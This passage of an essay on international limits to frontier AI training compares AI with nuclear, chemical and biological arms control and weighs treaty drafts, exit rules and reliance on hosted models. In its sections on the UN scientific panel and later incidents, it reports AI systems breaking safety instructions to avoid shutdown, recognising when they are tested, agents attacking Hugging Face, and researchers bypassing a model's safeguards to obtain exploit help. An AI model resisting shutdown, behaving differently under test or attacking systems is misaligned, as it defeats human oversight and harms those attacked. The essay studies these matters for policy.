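- Weak early rules can become stronger after warning signs.
- Regulators should look for a choke point, which for AI is probably computing power.
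- Leaders can choose not to pursue something within their reach.

He also sees where the comparison fails. The IAEA can inspect reactors because experts agree on what safe operation looks like, but they don't yet agree on this for AI. The nuclear taboo also came after Hiroshima, while states would have to make sacrifices for an AI treaty before anyone has seen a comparable disaster.

In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, Afina and Lewis (2023) saw no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI, whereas everyone knew what a nuclear bomb could do. The incidents of 2026 weaken this objection only a little, since they caused no deaths. Afina and Lewis also argue that bomb-making requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which inspectors can detect from tiny traces, while AI is essentially software. This objection is strong against controls on copying and adapting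 models, but weaker against a cap on frontier training, which still needs very large, power-hungry data centres.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that the analogy between AI and nuclear technology fails in three ways. AI is useful across the whole economy, while nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. AI also has no ingredient that suppliers can reliably withhold. Advanced chips come closest, but smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of them into China, and better algorithms reduce the need for them. Finally, a state either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, and even an old one changes its position in the world. The value of AI instead rises gradually with its performance.

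This last difference makes a fair line harder to draw, but it may also make restraint less of a sacrifice. An unfinished bomb has almost no deterrent value, whereas a model slightly below a training cap can do most of what a model slightly above it can. A late developer that stopped at the cap would give up only the most advanced capabilities, provided that the incumbents stopped there too.

### What abstaining costs

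The most serious problem for the fourth reply is that AI has so many uses. A country that gives up nuclear weapons gives up very little growth, and Article IV lets it keep its reactors. Italy and Japan joined partly to protect their growth, because ratification secured fuel for their power stations. A limit on frontier AI, by contrast, could restrict the economically valuable technology itself.

Suppose that "building" in the table of the two neighbours now means training frontier AI, and that it adds *g* units of growth beyond what a country could get by using other countries' models. The two results for building become *g* − 1 and *g* − 3.

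- If *g* is less than 1, nothing essential changes, and each state will abstain if it trusts the other.
- If *g* is between 1 and 3, each state does better by building whatever its neighbour does, although both would be better off if both abstained. Trust is no longer enough, and the treaty needs penalties or payments.
- If *g* is more than 3, both states gain more from building than from joint restraint, and neither has a reason to sign.

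If accidents could harm both countries, both thresholds would be higher, so a dangerous enough technology could still justify a treaty. But the NPT is a precedent for the first case, in which abstaining barely slows growth. Whether a training limit fits that case depends largely on the third reply, since good access to other countries' models would keep *g* small. It may well be small for Ghana, but it is probably larger for India, which could hope to sell frontier models as well as use them.

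The NPT also reassured states that their neighbours would not build nuclear weapons, but a similar AI treaty would offer less reassurance. Ghana has no reason to fear a frontier model from Côte d'Ivoire, which isn't training one. If Ghana fears any training runs, they are those of American and Chinese companies, and a treaty that exempted existing holders, as the NPT does, would let those continue.

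Safety is a further reason not to copy the NPT's exemption for states that already have the weapons. The NPT can count as a success with nine nuclear-armed states because deterrence and caution have so far kept them from using their weapons against each other. Deterrence offers no protection against a model that escapes its own developer. If the main danger is loss of control, it arises wherever developers train the most capable systems, which is among the incumbents. A treaty that let the incumbents continue would then leave most of the danger in place, so the danger wouldn't justify the treaty's inequality. The fourth reply is more convincing about misuse, since a few closely guarded models may be safer than many, but that is a reason to keep dangerous models away from careless people in every country, including the United States and China.

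## Fifth reply: a ban that binds every state alike

The fifth reply proposes a ban that applies equally to every state, with no exemption like the one the NPT makes for its five nuclear powers. If nobody may build the dangerous system, the ban does not deny late-developing countries anything that other states are allowed.

Defenders of this reply mostly want to ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every kind of mental work. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research organisation. In November 2025, MIRI's technical governance team published a related text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher,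 Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

Aaron Scher, who helped write the MIRI agreement, argues in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025) that a nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage over rivals, whereas a misaligned superintelligence would kill its owner along with everyone else. If so, a ban would deprive India, or any other state, only of a way to destroy itself. But this holds only while nobody knows how to align such a system. A superintelligence that reliably did what its owner wanted would be the most valuable thing a country could own, and a state could then reasonably ask whether the ban had left it with the same chances as other states.

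### Two weapons that no state may keep

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) forbids every party to develop, make, acquire or keep germs and toxins as weapons. It opened for signature on April 10, 1972, and entered into force on March 26, 1975, according to UNODA's *About the Biological Weapons Convention*. The Biological Weapons Convention Implementation Support Unit (2026) calls the BWC the first international treaty to outlaw an entire category of weapons, and counts 189 parties.

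The BWC has no inspection system, and Australian CDC's *International conventions and agreements* (2026) acknowledges that this has limited its effectiveness. A party that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council. But although all parties have the same duties, Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance* notes that China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States can each veto an investigation, including one into themselves. In March 2025 the UN Secretary-General was still urging a working group on compliance to move faster, according to Global Issues' *Biological weapons ‘must not only be unthinkable but also impossible’* (2025).

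The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) goes much further. It took effect in 1997, and the treaty draft from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* counts 193 parties. Members had to destroy any stockpiles they held, as Chemistry World's *World's declared stockpiles of chemical weapons destroyed as US finishes the job* explains. They also had to declare the plants that made the weapons. Scher and colleagues count 97 declared plants, most of them now verifiably destroyed. Any party can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspicious site in another member's territory.

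The last declared chemical weapon belonged to the United States. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which runs the inspections, confirmed that a plant in Kentucky had destroyed it on July 7, 2023 (OPCW, 2023). According to VOA, the American government's broadcaster, the work took the United States more than 30 years, and it was the first time an international body had verified the destruction of an entire declared category of weapons of mass destruction. This covers only declared weapons, and Inquirer's *US destroys its last chemical weapons, watchdog hails milestone* notes that some states probably keep secret reserves.

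The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) is the best precedent for the fifth reply, because powerful states gave up their chemical weapons under inspection. Its 193 parties outnumber the 191 of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so a treaty need not exempt powerful states to attract nearly every country. The treaty that bans nuclear weapons has far fewer members, but the nuclear powers reject it, whereas the main holders of chemical weapons joined the CWC.

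They may have joined because they had little to give up. VOA describes the American stockpile as obsolete, but the models that AI companies sell are hardly obsolete. Scher makes a similar comparison with the Montreal Protocol, the treaty against chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. He puts the market for those chemicals at about $10 billion when states negotiated the treaty, while Nvidia's shares alone were worth $4 trillion in August 2025. Annual sales and share value measure different things, but AI incumbents clearly have much more to lose than the chemical companies did.

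### Suppliers form a club

Equal duties under the two conventions have not given all parties equal access to chemistry and biology. The main complaint is about the Australia Group, a group of supplier states that first met in Brussels in June 1985, before the CWC existed. According to MP-IDSA's *Four Decades of the Australia Group*, they wanted to stop their own industries from unknowingly helping other countries make chemical weapons. They added biological agents to their controls after UN inspectors found evidence of an Iraqi biological weapons programme.

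The Australia Group agrees on common lists of chemicals, biological agents and manufacturing equipment, and each member then decides which exports to license (WTO's *Australia Group*). It meets in private to exchange intelligence and coordinate controls on exports to countries outside the group, according to NTI's *Australia Group (AG)*. A pesticide maker in a non-member country may therefore need a foreign government's permission to buy a reactor vessel, even if its own government has complied fully with the CWC.

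Developing countries object that the conventions promised them more than this. Article X of the BWC requires parties to help each other use biotechnology for peaceful purposes, and Article XI of the CWC covers economic and technological development. In November 2025 the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, joined China in asking for "full, effective and non-discriminatory" implementation of the CWC, including its provisions on development (Non-Aligned Movement, 2025). In another joint statement, they call Article XI essential to the treaty's object and purpose (Non-Aligned Movement).

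The Non-Aligned Movement makes the sharpest version of the complaint, asking states to remove "discriminatory restrictions such as unilateral sanctions". It names sanctions but not the Australia Group, although licensing by a group of suppliers raises much the same objection. States can object to such restrictions and still support inspection. A United Nations record from 2019 shows one delegation asking states to honour Article X and, in the same speech, calling for a binding protocol to verify compliance with the BWC.

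The suppliers answer that licensing serves both purposes of the conventions by impeding weapons programmes and encouraging legitimate trade (Australia Group). Members are supposed to choose measures that work, are practical and do not impede normal commerce (Australia Group). The group says that companies trade more confidently when a licence protects them from supplying a weapons programme by mistake, and that licensing has a minimal effect on total trade (Australia Group).

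This answer is reasonable about the danger, especially in biology, where no inspectors check what a buyer does with a fermenter. It is weaker on fairness, because a refusal that makes no visible difference to world trade can still stop the only vaccine plant in a small country. The group has at least admitted some former outsiders, including India and Argentina. An AI treaty that binds every state alike would probably produce a similar group unless it settled in advance who could buy chips and on what terms.

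### The proposals of 2025

Two public appeals in 2025 called for universal rules on AI. In September, scientists and public figures launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what no AI system may do or be used for. Later that year, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in" (quoted in Scher et al.).

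Neither appeal is a treaty. They would also affect a late developer differently. Kenya would lose nothing from a red line against letting AI launch nuclear weapons, for example. But a ban on superintelligence needs some way to stop developers before they reach it, and the MIRI agreement shows how much that might involve.

It sorts training runs by size. Developers could train without restriction below 10^22 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24, they would have to report a run in advance, give inspectors supervised access to their code and data, and use only techniques on an approved list. Anything above 10^24 would be illegal without a special exemption. Companies could keep running their existing models but not train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP.

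These limits are low. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already used more than 10^24 FLOP, including DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model that used about four times that amount.

The agreement would also require any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared facility. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, while inspectors, cameras and power measurements would show whether anyone was training a forbidden model. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so a small hidden cluster would be of little use to anyone trying to break the agreement.

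That calculation fails if training methods keep improving. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, it would be 1/81 of the original amount after four years, and those 16 chips could train a model as capable as today's 10^24 FLOP model in nine days. The agreement therefore restricts research into better general-purpose training methods, training spread across many sites, and more efficient AI chips. Checking compliance would require interviews with researchers, auditors inside companies and protection for whistleblowers. Scher calls it one of the plan's weak points.

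People could still use AI widely, because the agreement lets them run existing models and encourages research on specific applications such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling. Its technical body could also exempt safe projects from the training limits. The draft from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has the same training limits but a broader research ban. It would restrict improvements to frontier methods that make AI cheaper to develop, deploy or use, as well as training methods designed for ordinary consumer hardware, both of which poor countries have particular reason to want.

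Countries that stayed out would face severe pressure. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that someone else would catch up perhaps a couple of years into a pause by both countries. Both drafts would therefore normally deny AI chips to non-parties. They would also require authorisation for sales of other chips made with 28-nanometre or newer technology, including the processors in ordinary smartphones. Further measures run from sanctions and visa bans to sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. As with the NPT, a state could sign under such pressure without agreeing that the treaty was fair.

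### Is superintelligence as easy to define as a nerve agent?

A nerve agent such as sarin is a particular molecule that a laboratory can identify, but arms control doesn't always define what it bans by substance. According to the Australian CDC, the BWC leaves biological agents legal and forbids types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. A vaccine laboratory may therefore keep a dangerous bacterium, though nobody may stockpile tonnes of it.

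This approach protects poor countries well, because it leaves their hospitals and factories alone. It could also work for many AI red lines, since an inspector can ask what a system is for, but it would not work for superintelligence, which a company might build by accident while trying to make a better office assistant.

Both drafts define superintelligence as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity", which nobody could safely test for. Scher and colleagues would rather limit training by the resulting model's capabilities, but they say nobody can reliably predict those before training, so they limit the computation used instead. They add that any unauthorised training run above the limits legally counts as an attempt to build superintelligence.

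No country has a superintelligence, so banning it treats all countries equally in the strongest sense. But dozens of models have already used more than 10^24 FLOP, and a state that first reaches that limit after the treaty begins would not be allowed to cross it. The charge that incumbents are pulling up the ladder therefore applies to the substitute compute limit.

At the speeds that Scher and colleagues assume, the 4,000 H100s that India's government lent to Sarvam AI would reach 10^24 FLOP in about three days. If the company kept training past that point without permission, a language model meant for Indian schools would legally count as a suspected superintelligence project. India could ask for an exemption, but the United States or China could veto it.

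Ghana would lose much less, because it could still adapt existing models. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text. Under the 10^23 FLOP limit on further training, a team could therefore train an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters on about 240 billion more tokens. It could use 24 billion without asking anyone for permission. Even 24 billion tokens is probably more text than most African languages have online. The universal ban would thus prevent states from training large national models from scratch but leave them largely free to adapt existing ones.

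### Models and chips already in place

The CWC required states to destroy their chemical weapons, but the MIRI agreement lets incumbents keep their trained models. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for setting limits below what states already have, but under that treaty the United States and other naval powers also had to scrap dozens of large warships.

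There are decent reasons for this. Nobody can recall open-weight models that people have already downloaded, and shutting down hosted models would also cut off clinics that rent them. But a few American and Chinese companies would keep their closed models, and their customers in other countries could no longer hope for a local competitor trained at the same scale. This is grandfathering in practice, even though the text names no privileged states.

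Leaving existing models alone also makes the safety argument depend on timing. Scher and colleagues thought that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to do much by themselves to advance superintelligence. They concede that once models can do this, a treaty must control their use as well as further training. If Amodei is right that AI has begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a treaty that exempted existing models would protect the incumbents and leave part of the danger in place.

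The ban would also keep AI chips concentrated in the countries that already have them. Members could normally buy chips, but the council could cap total annual production at enough to replace old ones and allow modest growth. A country with few chips would then have trouble catching up with one that had millions. Buying the machines that make chips would be even harder, because the United States and China would both have to approve each transfer. Together with the limits on chip research, these restrictions would obstruct Malaysia's move from assembling chips to designing its own.

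A defender can point out that the incumbents would lose more in absolute terms. OpenAI and Google could not train their next models, and the United States would give up its technological lead, a loss the paper acknowledges. The models that followers adapted would also stop falling behind the frontier. This is a strong answer to the claim that the rule-makers gain from the ban itself, but a weaker one to the claim that they keep most of what they gained before it.

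### Who inspects, and who uses force?

The two drafts have nearly the same training limits but distribute power very differently.

| | MIRI agreement | The book's draft |
|---|---|---|
| First governing council | The United States and China | Five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected states |
| Approving a challenge inspection | Both must agree | A majority of the council |
| Approving a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors, either of whom can refuse | The treaty's own agency, whose silence for 30 days normally counts as approval |
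| Amending the treaty | The council alone | Any party may propose a change, and any party may block it |
| Paying for it | Council members | All parties, on a scale based on UN contributions |

Under the MIRI agreement, the United States could veto a challenge inspection of a data centre in Texas. China would still have its own intelligence agencies and a right to all the information the treaty's technical body collects. Kenya would have neither that right nor a vote. It could ask for an inspection or recommend an amendment, but the two powers could reject either.

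Scher and colleagues argue that the arrangement reflects geopolitical reality, since no agreement can work without the United States and China, and that a council of two can act quickly. Other states could join later. The proposal also allows less intrusive monitoring of sensitive sites, such as military data centres, though Scher and colleagues admit that different rules for different facilities could look unfair. The lighter monitoring would mainly benefit states that have such data centres.

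The draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is much closer to equal in practice. Every party has one vote in the general conference, which elects ten of the fifteen council members by region. Those ten could outvote the five permanent members and send inspectors to Texas, although the United States would have a say in which inspectors came.

Both drafts give every party the same right to take "Protective Actions" against a project that threatens to produce superintelligence. These can include cyberattacks and air strikes, and the other parties promise not to treat a proportionate action as aggression. Formally, Ghana and the United States could bomb each other's data centres on the same terms. But if the United States broke the MIRI agreement, Ghana's realistic remedy would be a complaint to a council on which the United States has a veto.

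Defenders can fairly reply that Ghana would have no better air force without the treaty, and that the companies it fears could then train whatever they liked. If a leading state broke a common rule, Ghana could also point to the breach, which it could not do under a treaty that exempted the leaders. But how equally a treaty shares power depends partly on how it is drafted, and the book's version gives weaker states enough votes to order an inspection. A late developer would have good reason to prefer that version, though Washington and Beijing would probably find the other version easier to sign.

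## Who judges the danger and decides when limits end

Even a ban that binds every state equally depends on someone judging that the danger is real and, later, that it has passed. A late-developing country could accept that an AI catastrophe would reach it and still refuse a limit if American and Chinese companies supplied the evidence and the American and Chinese governments decided when the limit ended. Defenders of limits have said much less about who should make these judgements than about the limits themselves. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that how to exit such an agreement has received little attention, and that some people see the lack of consensus on this as a barrier to reaching an agreement.

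### Forty experts from 37 countries

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to assess what researchers know about AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, according to AP. Secretary-General António Guterres then recommended 40 people, and the Assembly appointed them to three-year terms in February 2026 over American objections.

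The members come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany. Eight are from African countries, including Burkina Faso, Ethiopia and Uganda, twice as many as the United States and China have combined. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) calls for one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. The members elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021, as co-chairs.

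Each member of the Panel has promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. The donors it lists are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, and do not include the American or Chinese governments. But the United States called the selection "non-transparent". The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* also records Ukraine's complaint that the Russian member had close links with Russian state institutions, including a state-owned bank. Britain asked the Panel to publish its rules for using evidence and settling disagreements, and late developers could sensibly ask for the same.

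In its first report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and growing evidence that they sometimes do not. In laboratory tests, some AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading systems are also getting better at recognising when they are being tested, so a good result may not show how a system will behave in use.

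The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI returned to the subject in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The Panel concluded that stopping this attack did not guarantee that people could control more capable agents. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat the uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will remain controllable.

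These findings make it hard to dismiss the danger as something American companies invented. Members from Iran, Senegal and China support the July report along with the Americans, although the Panel does not expect each of them to endorse every point. But the Panel's mandate doesn't allow it to prescribe policy, so it has not said that a training limit is the right response. Its finding also wouldn't work well as a test for ending a limit, because states that kept one until science could guarantee that agents obey might keep it forever.

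The International AI Safety Report 2026, published on February 3, appears to offer a second opinion on the danger. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* describes it as the work of over 100 experts, with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The report makes no specific policy recommendations.

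But Bengio led that report too, and the Panel cites it for several of its own claims, so the two are less independent of each other than they look. A critic will add that Bengio publicly supports licensing frontier AI. That doesn't make the findings wrong. Ressa said the Panel required broad scientific consensus before including a finding, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). Still, a government that wanted an independent second opinion would need to get it from a different group of people.

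### Evidence that companies choose to share

Both bodies assess existing research and do not run their own tests of frontier models. The Panel acknowledges that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mostly receive the results developers choose to share. Outsiders can look for signs of dishonesty inside a closed model only if its owner gives them access. Even after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI chose which week the outside researchers would examine.

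The British and American AI safety institutes have more direct access to information than similar institutes elsewhere because frontier companies operate in their countries. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) recommends that the two institutes freely share testing standards, testing software and definitions of AI incidents with the others. They would decide case by case whether to share test results after a model's release. By default, they would not share earlier results or access to unreleased models.

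Her concerns are reasonable, since leaks could help criminals or rival states, and companies that have no legal duty to cooperate might stop doing so. But under her rules, an institute in Nairobi could learn how to test a model and still not see the results until the model was on sale, if at all, so it would be poorly placed to judge whether a limit should continue.

A treaty could help by requiring developers to admit evaluators who report to an international body and keep commercial secrets. Anthropic has already promised to admit outside evaluators, so the idea is not far-fetched. The Panel would need a new mandate to do this work, partly because its current one excludes military AI. If a cap also applied to armies, someone else would have to judge their models.

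### Finke's cap that rises

Finke's paper concerns a cap on the computation used to train a model. The cap rises when the parties meet an agreed *relaxation condition*. Finke expects a series of gradual increases, and a large enough increase would effectively end the agreement.

Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China sign, while some states with much less capacity, though still enough to matter, stay outside. He considers this pessimistic because he expects signatories to press the others to join. He also assumes that no signatory can switch off another's chips, so states would comply mainly to protect their reputations. India, Brazil and Nigeria could join later in this scenario, but they would not be among the states that first agreed on how the limits would end.

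The paper doesn't calculate how long a cap should last. Instead, it grades seven kinds of condition as high, medium or low on four qualities:

- accuracy, or how well the condition tracks the real risk
- how easily everyone can verify it
- how much freedom it leaves to states
- whether earlier treaties offer a precedent

A fixed date scores high on verification and precedent but low on accuracy, because it arrives whether or not AI has become safer. Progress in safety research and public preparedness is the only condition that scores high on accuracy, but it has little precedent. None of the arms-control and environmental treaties in Finke's survey names a specific achievement that would end the whole treaty.

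Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. These conditions would need the parties' approval. If the parties could not agree, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A party could also leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it.

Finke bases the four months on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement has bought enough chips for a training run at the cap and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest such project so far took about four months, and he wants the signatories to "have enough time to stay ahead of the non-signatory". This matters to late developers because the leaders could drop the limit when another country was about to reach it.

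There is a safety argument for this, because the outsider's training would be under no control. Finke also says he would not recommend the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically build frontier AI. That gives a country like India some bargaining power, since joining would remove the main reason for the clause. It could reasonably ask for a vote on the cap's future in return.

### Who can block the end?

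A limit might end on a fixed date, when a technical condition is met, or after a vote. Each rule gives a different party the power to keep the limit in place. With a vote, who holds that power depends largely on whether states vote to lift the limit or to renew it.

| Exit rule | Who can keep the limit in place |
|---|---|
| Fixed date, with no extension | Nobody |
| Technical condition | Whoever certifies the result, or holds the models needed to demonstrate it |
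| Vote to lift | Enough states to deny the required majority, or a single state if the rule is unanimity |
| Vote to renew | Only a group that can win the required majority |

A fixed end date is the safest rule for a country that fears a permanent cap. It is less reassuring to a country that fears the AI itself because, as Finke warns, companies confident that the limits will expire could spend the last years preparing to expand.

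Somebody has to choose the test for a technical condition, and that choice may not be neutral. Finke describes a study in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output. They often succeeded, though no tester did so on all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to anyone, several people defeated the system on all ten within five days. A company that wanted the cap lifted would prefer the first test, while one that wanted its rivals held back would prefer the second.

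If a limit ends only when certain conditions are met, those who benefit from it can also obstruct them. If the limit ended after a certain period without AI incidents, anyone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an incident. If it ended when all the leading states had joined a common AI project, any one of them could prolong it by not joining. And an incumbent that was doing well under the limit might have little reason to hurry the safety research that would allow others to exceed it.

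A treaty with no provision for ending it is even harder to escape. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Finke quotes, the parties can normally end such a treaty only by unanimous consent. An incumbent that benefited from the limit could therefore hold every other party to it.

### Two rules for one cap

In a hypothetical 2028 agreement, 60 states cap training at 10^26 FLOP. Only two of them, the United States and China, have frontier developers. By 2033 Indian companies have reached the cap and want to exceed it.

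Under the first rule, the cap ends only when the United States and China both agree to lift it. The MIRI agreement is similar, in that only those two countries can amend it at first. Under the second rule, the cap lapses in 2033 unless 31 of the 60 parties vote to renew it for five years. Even if the United States and China both vote for renewal, they need the votes of 29 states that have no frontier developer.

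Suppose that independent evaluators find in 2033 that developers could safely train models ten times larger, but the United States and China prefer the cap because their companies have most of the customers. Under the first rule, the cap stays whatever the other 58 states want, and one power's refusal would be enough to keep it. Under the second rule, it lapses if 30 states decline to renew it.

The evaluators might instead find that the danger is as great as ever, while the two powers want to resume their race. Under the first rule, the two powers can lift the cap together without consulting the 58 countries that share the danger. Under the second, any 31 of those countries can renew the cap. The two powers could still withdraw, but on Finke's terms they would have to give four months' notice and claim that extraordinary events had forced them to.

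Under the renewal rule, late developers can therefore do much to end an unjustified cap but little to keep a justified one. Unlike the first rule, this rule answers the part of the ladder-pulling charge that concerns how long caps last.

### Would wide voting end limits too early, or never?

A defender may fear that 58 governments with little expertise and a strong desire for growth would let a necessary limit lapse. The Panel says that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. This makes it more important that these governments have independent evidence, but doesn't show that they would vote recklessly. A state with no frontier developer gains little directly when other countries train larger models, and it shares the risk, so its government has less reason to vote to end a limit early than the US or Chinese government does.

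The NPT offers some support. In 1995 its mostly non-nuclear members could have insisted on another fixed term, but they made the treaty permanent. That is only one case, and the members gave up the leverage they would have had in later renewal votes. To preserve that leverage, an AI treaty should forbid indefinite extension.

It seems more likely that a leading power would buy votes, perhaps by offering cheap chips to 30 governments, or that renewal would fail because of an unrelated quarrel. To limit the damage, the treaty could raise the cap by only one step if renewal fails, say from 10^26 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and require another vote two years later. A mistaken vote would then allow training runs three times larger instead of removing the limit.

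The fear that the limit would never end is harder to answer. Fiji has no prospect of training a frontier model, so it would lose almost nothing if the limit were renewed, while India could lose a great deal. India would have one vote out of 60, and a majority of countries like Fiji could keep it under the cap for decades. Counting all states without frontier developers together hides the fact that they do not all have the same interests.

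One remedy is to make each renewal harder, for example by requiring 31 votes in 2033, 40 in 2038 and 48 in 2043. By the third vote, 13 states could end the limit. But if the danger were growing, this would make the limit easiest to end when the world needed it most. The parties could keep the requirement at 31 whenever an expert body found the danger unresolved, though that would give the experts real power and make every appointment a political contest.

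It is also unclear whether the leading powers would accept a renewal vote. The United States objected even to a purely advisory panel, and its representative said, according to AP, that it would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies". A compromise might require both the two leading powers and a majority of the other parties to approve each renewal. The cap could then not be extended if the United States objected, and the leading powers could not keep it without the consent of most late developers. This would make the limit more fragile, because either leading power could end it by refusing to renew.

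## Whether hosted access can replace a country's own frontier capability

While a cap on frontier training lasts, most late-developing countries will rely on AI that foreign companies own and run. Supporters of benefit sharing think this access is enough for growth if it comes with some money and the freedom to adapt models. But a country can use a model every day without any control over it, and they and their critics disagree about how much that control matters.

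Hosted access should be compared with what a country could realistically build, since hardly any country can be fully independent. India's Sarvam AI trains its models on Nvidia chips, and the US government could stop it from buying more. But Sarvam could keep using the chips it already has and any models it had finished. A chip cutoff therefore weakens a country over several years, rather than stopping its work the same day, as a loss of hosted access can.

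Five questions help to show how good a substitute hosted access is:

- **Withdrawal:** who can end access, and how quickly?
- **Inclusion:** who gets the most capable models, and who chooses them?
- **Adaptation:** can people fit the model to their own languages and laws?
- **Data:** who can see what users send?
- **Skill and bargaining power:** does using the model leave the country better able to build, test or negotiate later?

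### The suspension of June 2026

In early April 2026, Anthropic gave roughly 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Hindustan Times' *India joins global cyber elite as Anthropic expands ultra-powerful ‘Mythos’ AI* reports that most of them were American. Anthropic wanted the programme, called Project Glasswing, to help defenders repair important software before attackers had similar tools. On June 2 it announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first group had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by then.

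A week later, on June 9, the company released newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners.

In a letter on Friday, June 12, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's account of the letter, carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models kept running, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

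Lutnick's letter gave no specific reason. Anthropic later learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and show how to exploit one of them. The company called this a minor finding. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration thought Anthropic had failed to take Amazon's concerns seriously.

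On June 26 Lutnick dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. He lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide from July 1, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Press reports disagree about who lost access in between. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* points out that the shutdown was not total. Lutnick's letter, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes, named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so the American companies Cisco and Dragos could keep using Mythos Preview, the April model. But according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic's Mythos still accessible to early users despite US shutdown order*, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, could not get into Mythos Preview after the order,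 although it had an invitation to use it.

The Financial Express article *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's powerful AI models* reported that India had started to regain access before the controls ended. Anthropic's account doesn't support this. On June 30 the company wrote that it had restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations and was still working with the government on access for foreign partners. In a one-line update the next day, it said access to both models was back but didn't mention those partners.

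### Who can switch it off?

Hosted access fails the withdrawal test, because one cabinet member ended it with a letter. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). When Lutnick restored access for some organisations, he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Yasmine Abdillahi, a fellow at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, writes that African governments read about the order in Monday's news and had no opportunity to appeal.

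Americans lost both models too, so the case doesn't show that foreigners always do worse than Americans. The episode lasted less than three weeks. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few people depended on it yet, and users could fall back on older Claude models.

The harm from a withdrawal depends mostly on what the model was used for and whether anything can replace it. A service that is unavailable for 19 days still works for 95% of the year, and a school could tolerate that. A bank that relied on the model to detect break-ins might lose more in those 19 days than the model had saved it all year.

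Foreign users probably regained access sooner because Americans had lost it too. Fable 5 had users everywhere, and they all got it back at the same time, whereas Mythos 5 had only a few chosen users, and American organisations got it back first. One episode is weak evidence, but a government that cuts off its own voters and companies has an obvious reason to settle the matter quickly. Foreign users had this protection only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from Americans. If AI companies begin to verify nationality, the next order could cut off foreigners alone, who would then have fewer allies in Washington.

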